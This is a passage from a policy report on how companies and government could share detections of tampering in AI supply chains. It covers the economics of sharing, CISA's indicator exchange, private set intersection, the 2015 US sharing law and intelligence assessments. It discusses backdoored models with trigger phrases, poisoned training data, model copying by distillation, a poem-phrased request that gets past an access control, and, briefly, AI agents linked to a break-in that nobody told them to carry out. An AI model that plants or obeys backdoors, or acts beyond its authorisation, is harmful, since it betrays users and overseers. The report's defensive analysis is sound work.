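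Even enforced sharing doesn't always improve security. It lowers each firm's total cost, which is its security budget plus its expected losses, but the firm's chance of a breach can go up or down. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its budget by about 8%, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm saves more than its expected losses increase. A hospital that uses the firm's product would face a slightly higher risk and get none of the savings.

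Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic because their model includes customers. In it, two competing firms choose how much to share and how much to spend on security, then set their prices. Customers who know the firms are cooperating on security are more willing to buy from either. Sharing by one firm therefore encourages the other to share more and spend more on security, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model a firm spends less when its partner helps it.

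In this model, the firms also share more when customers can switch more easily between their competing products, because better security raises demand and reduces the pressure to cut prices. Larger firms share more because they spread the benefit over more sales. The firms never share everything, though, because the risk of leaks eventually outweighs the gain.

These results depend on how customers react. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything if one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product. A bank choosing between two AI models is unlikely to know whether either developer shared a trigger phrase last month, so developers probably gain little from customers' trust by sharing routine detections. Gordon and colleagues' prediction seems closer to the truth for these detections. Joining a well-known exchange may bring a larger benefit, because a company can advertise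 its membership.

In both models, firms decide only once whether to share. Later work has looked for ways to overcome free-riding. Naghizadeh and Liu modeled repeated dealings between firms, and Laube and Böhme studied the use of audits for reports to authorities.

### What happened to CISA's automated exchange

The record of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) supports some of this theory. CISA has run this free service since 2016 to pass technical signs of attacks, called indicators, between computer systems. A private company joins by signing the terms of use and then receives the public collection. The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department. The indicator counts include a smaller number of defensive measures.

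| Year | Indicators shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 33 | 155 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million, stopped contributing. In the previous report, as quoted by The Record, the inspector general attributed the agency's departure to "unspecified security concerns". The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants that supply data. CISA began working on one in September 2024.

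The recovery in 2024 also came from a single participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers' data. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, more than four million indicators to each. Without it, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million. Total participation was still 65% lower than in 2020.

Free-riding could explain such heavy dependence on one contributor, but not why the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 to 71 in three years. In the ten-laboratory case, no laboratory would give up a free supply of useful data. Many of the participants who left may therefore have found that the data wasn't worth the trouble of receiving it. DHS OIG (2022) had already reported limited progress on the quality of the information.

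The private participants that the inspector general interviewed called AIS useful. But only ten of the 135 participants asked for feedback gave any, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 for each participant in 2024. In September 2025, CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

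The platform's contribution also shows the value of making sharing easy. If software passes on each indicator automatically, sharing a detection takes almost no effort, and the company needs little in return. An exchange for AI supply chains could handle checksums and network addresses this way, but someone would still have to decide whether to release a trigger phrase or a poisoned sample.

### Sharing against a common copier

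AI laboratories may already be sharing one kind of detection data. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". A developer distils a model by training a cheaper one on its answers, and the three companies' terms of service forbid this kind of copying. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, so the exchange is probable but not confirmed.

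At the costs in the ten-laboratory case, an exchange with only three members would leave them all worse off, because each would pay $300,000 to save $200,000. If Bloomberg is right, data about copying must be cheaper to share or more valuable to receive than in that case, and it is probably both. US authorities estimate that such copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A company also risks little embarrassment by admitting that someone wanted to copy its model. And since the copier competes with all three, none of them has much to gain when another is copied.

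The exchange of information about copying is weak evidence that the same companies would share news of a backdoor in their own published models. Disclosing a backdoor would embarrass the company and might send customers to its rivals.

### Incentives that need no reporting law

**Access only for contributors** deals with free-riding directly. If each quarter's data goes only to laboratories that contributed that quarter, a laboratory that withholds its data gains nothing instead of $900,000, and sharing pays immediately. Liu and Rahimian (2026) studied this rule for firms that pool forecasts of market demand, in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*. They found it can sustain full sharing in a larger group but not between two firms. Adding random noise to protect each firm's data doesn't solve the two-firm problem, because it also makes the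 pooled forecast less useful.

Two firms may still share if the exchange adds good information of its own. This finding concerns demand forecasts, not attack data, but an AI exchange could apply the same idea by adding detections from CISA or a model-hosting site. Liu and Rahimian also find that early members can make joining more attractive to later ones, so it may make sense to start with a few large laboratories.

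The rule has practical weaknesses. A laboratory can satisfy it by handing over an old network address while keeping its best detection to itself. A laboratory that found nothing this quarter looks the same as one that withheld its findings. Hospitals would rarely have anything to contribute, but the exchange could let them receive warnings anyway because they don't compete with the laboratories.

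**Anonymous submission** reduces what a company loses to bad publicity when it shares a finding. If bad publicity accounts for $200,000 of the $300,000 cost, hiding the finder's name cuts the cost to $100,000, and the required value of *d* falls from 0.33 to 0.11. But full anonymity makes it impossible to reward contributors or expel those who withhold. It would also let a malicious member report a competitor's clean model as poisoned. A trusted intermediary could avoid both problems by checking each submission and keeping the name to itself. AIS offers limited protection of this kind, since CISA needs a private participant's consent before naming it to other federal agencies. Participation fell anyway, so anonymity isn't enough if the data has little value.

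Purchasing conditions give a laboratory a business reason to share. A government department or hospital group could buy only from suppliers that belong to an exchange and promise to share what they find. A supplier that withheld a detection would then risk losing the contract. If withholding saves $300,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the contract has to be worth more than $3 million in profit for that risk to outweigh the saving. Buyers can easily check membership but not whether a supplier has withheld a detection. They also have no influence over someone who gives a model away on a public download page.

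**Insurance discounts** work best when one insurer covers many laboratories. If its policies cover the losses that sharing prevents, an insurer of all ten saves $900,000 on each shared detection, so it could refund the finder's $300,000 and keep $600,000. An insurer that covers only the finder and two others saves $200,000, which is less than the refund. Companies may also fear that the insurer will use their detections to raise premiums or reject claims, so it would have to promise not to.

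**Rewards for finders** cover the cost of sharing and solve the problem of some members detecting more than others. Suppose each of the nine recipients pays $40,000 for a shared detection. The finder receives $360,000, which is $60,000 more than its cost, and each recipient still gains $60,000. The laboratory with five detections a quarter now gains $840,000 instead of losing $600,000. Members might try to avoid paying, but an unpaid bill is much easier to see than a withheld detection. The exchange could also pay independent researchers, who have no product to protect.

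Rewards may attract fraud. Someone could plant a backdoor in an obscure model and claim the money for finding it. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives can encourage breaches. The exchange could reduce this risk by paying only after another member has reproduced the finding, and paying more for findings in models that people use.

Rewards paid from compulsory membership fees look like the strongest of these incentives for laboratories, because they don't depend on catching anyone who withholds. But the rewards may be too small when reporting a detection would seriously damage the finder's business.

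### Comparing lists without showing them

A company may want to know whether another has seen the same attack without revealing everything it has found. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies compare their lists of findings and learn only which entries appear on both.

It might seem enough to scramble each entry with a standard formula and compare the results. But there are only about 4.3 billion network addresses of the older, still common type. A curious partner could scramble all of them and look for matches. Secret keys prevent this:

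1. Laboratories A and B write their entries in the same format and use a public formula to turn each entry into a number.
2. Each chooses a secret key and uses it to mask its own numbers. In the example below, masking means raising a number to the power of the key, dividing by 47 and keeping the remainder. A's key is 5 and B's is 7.
3. They exchange the masked lists.
4. Each masks the other's list again with its own key and returns it in the same order.
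5. They compare the numbers that now have both masks. The order of the masks doesn't affect the result, so an entry on both lists ends up as the same number.

| Entry | Starting number | After its owner's mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's server name | 3 | 8 | **12** |
| A's package name | 10 | 31 | 15 |
| B's server name | 3 | 25 | **12** |
| B's network address | 20 | 26 | 11 |

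Both laboratories see that 12 appears twice, and each knows which of its own entries produced it. A learns that B has another entry but not what it is. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the keys or the hidden entries.

In July 2026, a routine comparison of their lists might have shown OpenAI and Hugging Face sooner that they were investigating the same intrusion, if both had listed the name of OpenAI's server. The companies would still have needed to talk, because a match would show only that the lists shared an item, not what had happened. Ten laboratories would need 45 such comparisons, one for each pair, and software could run them every night even if no one suspected a connection.

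A partner using this method can add guesses to its list to find out whether the other side has them, so the companies should limit the number of entries and perhaps ask for evidence behind them. The method also finds only exact matches. If an attacker changes one character of a package name, the two versions become different numbers and don't match.

Comparing detections also doesn't help a laboratory that hasn't noticed the attack, since it has no entry to match. Instead, the laboratory can enter the checksums of all the models it runs, and the finder can enter the checksums of files it knows to be bad. They can arrange the exchange so that only the laboratory sees the matches, which lets it learn of any bad files without revealing to the finder which models it uses. A hospital that had tuned its model could use the same service if it had kept the checksum of the original download.

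## Legal protection and organisations for sharing

A laboratory that thinks a detection is worth sharing still needs its lawyers' approval. They may fear a lawsuit over what the company reveals, an accusation of collusion with rivals, a journalist's public-records request or a regulator who uses the data against the company. In May 2000 a financial-industry sharing group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did, but it didn't alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus then reached an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, uses the case as an example of the harm legal caution can do.

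Congress responded to such fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects much of the data that defenders of AI supply chains would want to exchange, but its drafters didn't have AI in mind, and it has lapsed twice.

### What the law protects

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows anyone outside the federal government to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government, or with anyone else outside it, for a cybersecurity purpose. A cyber threat indicator is, roughly, any information another defender needs to recognise a threat. A defensive measure is a technique, signature or tool that detects or blocks one.

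Suppose a hospital finds the trigger phrase of a backdoor in its AI assistant and sends the phrase to a bank that runs the same model. If the model's publisher sues the hospital for sharing it, the court must promptly dismiss the case, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). The bank has the same protection for receiving it. The law protects only sharing and receiving the phrase, so a patient who was harmed because the assistant left out an allergy can still sue. The law also creates no duty to act on a warning, so a bank that ignores one doesn't violate this statute, though it might be negligent under other law.

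To be protected, the hospital must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection with the threat before sharing. If it found the phrase in a referral letter, it can share the phrase but must remove the patient's name. The hospital can also attach lawful restrictions, such as a ban on publishing the phrase, and the bank must follow them.

Rivals may exchange threat indicators without violating antitrust law, but the exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanging customer lists or future competitive plans. AI laboratories could therefore tell one another that a supplier's model contains a backdoor, but agreeing never to buy from that supplier again would be legally risky.

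An indicator shared with the government is exempt from public-records laws, and sharing it doesn't waive the company's trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Regulators can't use it in an enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. Under the U.S. Code, investigators may also use it against certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets, so a company that has broken one of those laws may not be protected.

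Under the U.S. Code, the law doesn't override contracts. If an AI supplier's licence forbids a bank to reveal test results, the supplier could argue that the bank broke the contract by sharing them, and the bank would reply that the law bars any lawsuit over sharing. The wording of the law supports both arguments, so a careful buyer would settle the matter in the contract.

The law also gives federal agencies no power to require indicators in exchange for their own or as a condition of a government contract. These requirements are two of the stronger incentives for sharing. A private exchange could limit access to contributors, and a hospital group could make sharing a condition of purchase, but CISA would need authority from another law to do either.

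### Does a backdoor's trigger count?

All this protection applies only if the data is an indicator or a defensive measure. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a method of getting a legitimate user to help the attacker unwittingly, or the actual or potential harm from an incident. A catch-all adds "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law prohibits its disclosure.

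A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The words "may result" make this definition much broader than CISA's proposed reporting rule, which requires an actual impact. A hospital that finds a dormant backdoor probably has no duty to report it to CISA, but it has a good argument that the law would protect it if it shared the trigger.

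The table applies these definitions to four kinds of detection data. No court appears to have ruled on any of these kinds, so the last column is a judgement based on the wording of the definitions.

| Detection data | Why it may qualify | Weak point | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sample | It helps others recognise an attempt to corrupt a model | The attacker may only have posted text on a public page | Covered if somebody planted it as sabotage |
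| Backdoor's trigger | It shows how a user can unwittingly set off the attack | Some backdoors defeat no security control | Covered if the backdoor leaks records or runs commands; probably covered if it corrupts summaries |
| Suspicious weights | They may point to a vulnerability | A score alone identifies neither a threat nor a flaw | Doubtful |
| Failed behavioural test | It may reveal a way past a security control | The failure may be an ordinary mistake | Depends on what the model did |

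**The trigger** is the easiest of the four to defend. A doctor who pastes a referral letter into the assistant has legitimate access and doesn't know that the letter contains the phrase. If the model then sends records to an outside address, the phrase is part of a method of getting round the hospital's controls. If the model only drops an allergy from a summary, the hospital would find it harder to name a control that the phrase defeated. It would have to rely on the catch-all and argue that somebody set out to corrupt its information.

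A poisoned sample may not count as a threat, because the definition excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and text on a web page is speech. Someone who plants a command in a fake technical note so that an AI agent will later run it could hardly claim that protection, but a website owner who fills their own pages with nonsense to annoy the companies that copy them has a better claim. A laboratory often won't know which of these it has found. The catch-all's exception for disclosures that other laws prohibit could also apply if the sample contains somebody's medical details.

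**Suspicious weights** are hard to fit into the Code's definition of a vulnerability, which is an attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure", because it isn't settled that weights count as software. The definition also covers anomalous activity that appears to indicate a vulnerability, but an unusual pattern in a stored file isn't obviously activity. Defensive measures, however, include techniques that detect a *suspected* threat or vulnerability in information stored on a system. The laboratory could therefore share the scanner and its settings with more confidence than the scanner's score for one model, and recipients could scan their own copies.

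Sharing the result of a failed behavioural test can qualify for legal protection even if no attacker caused the failure. If an assistant reveals any patient's record when a user phrases the request as a poem, its operator has found a way past an access control, whether or not anyone planted it. If the assistant gives bad advice about a drug and nothing suggests tampering, the operator has found a product fault. A law about cybersecurity threats doesn't clearly protect a company that tells its competitors about such a fault, even though it might be more dangerous than the leak.

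The same reading helps with control incidents. The definition requires an unauthorised effort but doesn't say a human must make it. The server name and stolen credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face would therefore very probably have qualified as indicators, even though nobody had told the agents to attack.

### Copying and other doubtful cases

The clearest gap in protection concerns copying models by distillation. The law excludes any action that "solely" violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. Someone who copies a model by opening an account and asking a million questions may have done nothing beyond violating those terms. The exclusion wouldn't apply if they used stolen credentials. It may not apply to violations of a business contract either, since the text refers to consumer terms, but the laboratory would still have to explain which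 system's security was under attack. Bloomberg described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing information about copying, and this sharing may therefore have weaker protection than sharing information about malware.

Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat data, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he would "absolutely" update them to include distillation attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI, and that some observers want broader definitions so that companies know which information it protects.

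Legal uncertainty can discourage a company from sharing even when it would win in court. CNAS notes that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its guidance on the law in November 2025 without mentioning AI. DHS and the Attorney General could fix this fairly easily without waiting for Congress. The law already requires them to publish guidance on the types of information that qualify, so they could add a trigger phrase and a poisoned sample as examples. These wouldn't bind a judge, but a company's lawyer could cite them as official guidance.

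Congress's audit office, GAO, reached a similar conclusion in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, though the report is mostly about the use of AI in attack and defence, not tampering with AI. Several experts GAO consulted called insufficient data sharing a key challenge, and the report's 16 policy options include better threat sharing. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts saw uncertainty over liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and wanted a long-term renewal of the 2015 law. The blog also notes that GAO didn't mention the law's expiry, due three weeks after the report was published.

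### A law with an expiry date

Congress originally gave the law ten years. The table shows what has happened since they ended.

| Period | Standing of the law |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a funding bill |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending bill |
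| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the law's protections don't cover new activity. Ordinary law applies instead, and it doesn't always discourage sharing. In 2014, before the law existed, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company would have to rely on that assurance and its own contracts, without the guarantee that a court would dismiss a lawsuit.

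A congressional staff member quoted by CNAS predicted that threat information would fall by "maybe" 80 to 90% if the law expired. Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. His experience suggests that established exchanges can survive a few weeks without the law, but it doesn't show what a permanent expiry would do, because both lapses were short and companies could reasonably expect Congress to end them. He thought uncertainty about the law might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This would affect AI more than banking, because many AI laboratories have only recently begun to exchange threat data.

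Members of both parties support a long renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, does not. He wants the renewal to forbid federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects partly to the agency CISA, which dealt with those companies over online content during the Biden administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

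The law's supporters have therefore tried to renew it through the annual defence bill. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that the House passed its version of the bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. Section 1706 of that version would renew the sharing law through 2035. MeriTalk reports that it would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's procedures and guidance, and require the government to keep a system for sharing indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked the bill's negotiators on 1 November to keep the section.

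To settle whether a trigger phrase is an indicator, Congress would have to change the definition of an indicator, or the updated guidance would have to give examples. A definition of AI won't settle it, and MeriTalk doesn't list a new definition of an indicator among the changes. The ten-year extension may help a hospital or laboratory more than the definition of AI.

The Senate never debated its own defence bill because a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 in July. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Thune hoped to release the text that weekend. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some leading legislators on funding opposed combining the defence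 bill with government funding, and that others feared the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades.

As of 4 December, the law could be extended for ten years, be extended briefly again, or lapse for a third time a week later. A short extension might last only until 31 March, which the White House suggested as a possible end date for the next stopgap, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A laboratory negotiating a sharing agreement in December should decide now what members will do if the protection ends while the agreement is in force.

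### Where a company can send what it finds

The law permits sharing but doesn't provide a recipient who can use the data. Several organisations could pass on a warning about a tampered model, and they differ mainly in who their members are.

| Body | What goes in | Who sees it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's automated exchange | Addresses, checksums and other technical indicators | Participating companies and federal agencies | A machine-readable feed |
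| CISA's AI playbook | A company's account of an AI incident or weakness | CISA, and partners the sender allows | Alerts, advice and technical help |
| Existing ISACs | Members' indicators and questions | Members in one industry, and some partners | Alerts and discussion among members |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and worrying model capabilities | Its member companies | Warnings to members; published guidance |
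| AI-ISAC, as proposed | AI security threats | Critical infrastructure companies and government | Warnings across industries |

CISA's automated exchange suits checksums better than trigger phrases, but the Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the exchange can also send information manually and still have the law's protection.

In January 2025, CISA published its AI playbook, a voluntary guide meant to make attacks on AI systems easier to report. It lists what a company might include in a report, such as the affected model or dataset, the signs of attack and the steps taken so far. The company marks how widely CISA may share the information. The playbook creates no new legal protection and does not require CISA to warn every user of the affected model.

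An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which companies in one industry exchange threat information. Hospitals, banks and technology companies each have one. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. Eight months later, the Center for a New American Security still described it as something the plan called for, and said such projects needed years of planning.

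The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, would prefer that the government use existing centres rather than create a new one. It has a good case, because existing centres already have members, confidentiality agreements and staff whom the members know, and a new centre would have to establish all of these. Keeping members is hard too, as the decline of CISA's automated exchange shows. Hospitals also have limited staff to read alerts, and those staff already read the ones from the health industry's centre.

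But few of those centres can check whether a phrase really activates a backdoor, or whether the backdoor survives in a model tuned from the original. A small technical team could do this testing for all the existing centres, which can already distribute information, so hospitals and banks wouldn't have to join anything new. The team would need common reporting formats and coordinated ways of sharing, both of which participants discussed at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

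If the government led an AI-ISAC, its members' legal position would also change. Companies that share data with one another are protected from lawsuits whichever private body they use, but once the federal government receives the data, that protection depends on the channel used to share it.

The Frontier Model Forum's members include the largest American developers, which have the people who could test a trigger. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The 2015 law covers vulnerabilities and threats more clearly than capabilities. A discovery that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen isn't obviously an indicator of a threat to a computer system, and the model's abilities might count as future competitive plans, which the antitrust exemption doesn't cover. The hospital and DeepSeek, whose model the hospital may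 be running, don't belong to the Forum, so a warning shared there reaches them only if the Forum or a member passes it on.

Gold Eagle, which opened in July 2026, handles software flaws that AI has found. If an AI system found a flaw in the library that loads a hospital's model, Gold Eagle would be a suitable place to report it, because the library's maintainers can write a patch. It isn't meant for reporting poisoned models, and it doesn't help with a backdoor in the weights, which may have no patch.

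For now, a hospital that confirms a backdoor in a model would do best to tell its industry's information-sharing centre and CISA on the same day, and send the evidence to the model's developer. If the developer belongs to the Forum, it can alert its competitors there. These reports would not reach a bank that downloaded the model from a public page and belongs to none of these exchanges, so somebody still has to publish the model's checksum.

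### Why it matters that CISA is in the room

The White House's Super Intelligence Force doesn't include CISA, and the omission is in dispute. CISA co-wrote the October practices on control incidents, but voluntary reports under those practices go to NIST and the NSA, and a Pentagon official is designing the channel for developers' warnings.

The 2015 law gives a strong practical reason to involve CISA or its parent department, DHS. With a few exceptions, a company that sends an indicator to the government by email, web form or automated feed is protected from lawsuits only if it uses the DHS process. The President can designate another agency to run a second process after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the U.S. Code rules out the Department of Defense, including the NSA.

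A company that emailed a backdoor's trigger only to the NSA could therefore still rely on the public-records exemption and the limits on regulators, but probably not on the protection from lawsuits. The same would apply to a warning channel run by the Pentagon. But one of the exceptions lets a company talk to any federal agency about an indicator it has already shared, in order to describe the threat or develop a defence. The company can therefore send the trigger to DHS first and then discuss it with the NSA's specialists.

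CISA also may not be able to do the job well at present. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding, and the White House has asked for deeper cuts. A seat on the task force wouldn't give CISA more analysts, but it would bring someone into the discussion who knows which address a company has to write to.

Until March 2025, many meetings between companies and officials took place under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS then dissolved and has since replaced. CIPAC was exempt from the federal law that generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and publish their records. Such an exemption lets executives and officials discuss a weakness in private, but it doesn't protect companies from lawsuits or antitrust law, or stop a regulator at the meeting from using what it hears.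 To get those protections for a trigger phrase, a laboratory still needs the 2015 law, and should submit the phrase through the DHS process before bringing it to the meeting.

### Twelve months of leniency

In November 2026 the government received a recommendation that federal agencies limit liability for 12 months for companies that report AI incidents. The proposal goes beyond the sharing of indicators. Emergent described it under the headline *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, but liability would not ease until an agency adopted the recommendation.

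A federal policy of not seeking penalties from companies that come forward would bind only the agencies that adopted it. It wouldn't stop a patient from suing over a drug reaction, or a bank from suing over stolen data, because other laws give them the right to sue. Nor would it prevent a state from acting, and California has already sued OpenAI over its testing of advanced models. The 2015 law can end private lawsuits because Congress wrote that into the statute, but this protection covers only lawsuits about the sharing itself.

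The recommendation still allows private lawsuits. This protects the people harmed, but it leaves companies with more to fear than the recommendation's supporters might hope, because a class action by thousands of patients could cost a large developer far more than a fine.

The 12-month period also creates a problem for reporting backdoors. If it is a trial after which the policy ends, a company that discovers a backdoor in the thirteenth month gets no protection for reporting it. If the period instead starts with each report, an agency could wait a year and then open a case based on that report. Before advising a company to report, its lawyer would want to know which meaning applies and to get a promise that the agency won't use the report after the period ends.

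## How intelligence agencies could assess the threat

A company that reports a backdoor can describe what it found on its own systems, but it usually can't tell who planted the backdoor or whether the same people are targeting another model. Intelligence agencies have sources that companies lack, such as intercepted messages, informants and years of records on known hacking groups. They can combine these with company reports in a threat assessment, which gives an agency's judgement of who could do what harm, how likely it is, and how confident the agency is. If the agency publishes the assessment, it can help a hospital decide how thoroughly to test a downloaded model and help legislators decide whether a reporting law is worth its cost.

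The main US assessment has no entry on AI supply chains, but the method for writing one is public.

### From a question to a judgement

Analysts begin with a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether a foreign state will, within the next 12 months, plant a backdoor in an open-weight model that American hospitals use. In principle, somebody could check the answer at the end of that period.

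Analysts then collect information, which might include a hacking group's messages, details of the accounts that uploaded altered models, detection data from laboratories and incident reports to CISA. They also have to judge each source, because an informant may be lying and five reports may all repeat the same original claim.

Next, agencies compare rival explanations for the attack. The most useful evidence fits one explanation much better than the others. A backdoor that sends patient records abroad does little to distinguish a criminal from a spy, because it fits both about equally well.

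The final judgement includes a likelihood, which describes the event, and a confidence level, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Someone about to toss a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. An analyst might also put the chance that a state was involved in a break-in at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new message could move the estimate to 10% or 90%.

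The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets their rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must explain both likelihood and confidence but may not state the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They must also separate information from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds.

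### Seven bands of likelihood

In March 1951, American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him he had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. His essay *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts this and argues for giving such phrases fixed meanings.

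ODNI now gives analysts two sets of terms, and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

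"Unlikely" can describe an event with a more than 40 percent chance of happening, which is much higher than many readers would guess. A commentator in The Cipher Brief doubts that analysts use the probability scale much. He finds it cumbersome and thinks the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call. That may be true inside government, but a hospital reading a published assessment can't ask the analyst what "unlikely" meant.

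Kent also separated facts that somebody could discover from things nobody could yet know. The Soviet leaders might not have decided whether to attack, in which case no spy could have found out. An assessment of a dormant backdoor should likewise give one likelihood that a state has already altered the model and another that it will ever use the trigger, since its use may depend on a crisis that hasn't happened.

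### What the 2026 US assessment leaves out

By law, US intelligence agencies report to Congress every year on worldwide threats. The March 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), concentrates on the following year. Its AI section deals mostly with competition. ODNI calls China the most capable competitor and says it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. ODNI also notes that only a few regions make advanced chips.

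The assessment contains nothing about poisoned training data or tampered or stolen models. It covers supply chains in the context of trade and rivalry, for instance in a warning that a war over Taiwan would disrupt the supply of technology.

ODNI describes attackers who could target an AI supply chain, though it doesn't connect them to AI models or their data. It rates China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. It says North Korea gets IT workers hired under false identities and increasingly uses insiders to get around security. An insider with the wrong storage permissions can alter a model's weights. ODNI also reports that ransomware groups are shifting to faster, more frequent attacks.

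Timing explains part of the omission. ODNI used information available up to 14 March, ten days before the LiteLLM attack and four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. But attackers had compromised a PyTorch dependency in 2022, and researchers had been warning about poisoned data for years.

Critics found other gaps. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's general treatment of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific operations already under way. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment omitted disinformation, which would probably have included propaganda aimed at training data. ODNI offers policymakers more detail in classified briefings, which may well cover all of this, but a hospital's IT department doesn't receive them.

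### The map that Biden ordered and Trump cancelled

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024, ordered something close to the missing entry. It gave ODNI and several departments 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. They also had to keep the work up to date and take steps to reduce the risks. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) reproduces much of the text with comments by the think tank's researchers.

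The deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Donald Trump took office. One CNAS researcher had predicted that any deadline after the inauguration would depend on whether the next administration was willing to continue. Another said this part of the memorandum got less attention than stopping the spread of chip technology, because so much of the supply chain runs through allied countries.

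It is not publicly known whether ODNI finished the list. If it did, the list may be classified. The order no longer stands, because Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and objected to its "ideological mandates", but did not single out the supply-chain list.

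Trump's memorandum changes what the agencies look for. It requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, which it defines to include data pipelines and models as well as chips. This would cover the Chinese model on a hospital's server, but it less clearly covers an American model trained on poisoned web pages. An order to map weak points would have covered the poisoned model regardless of who made it.

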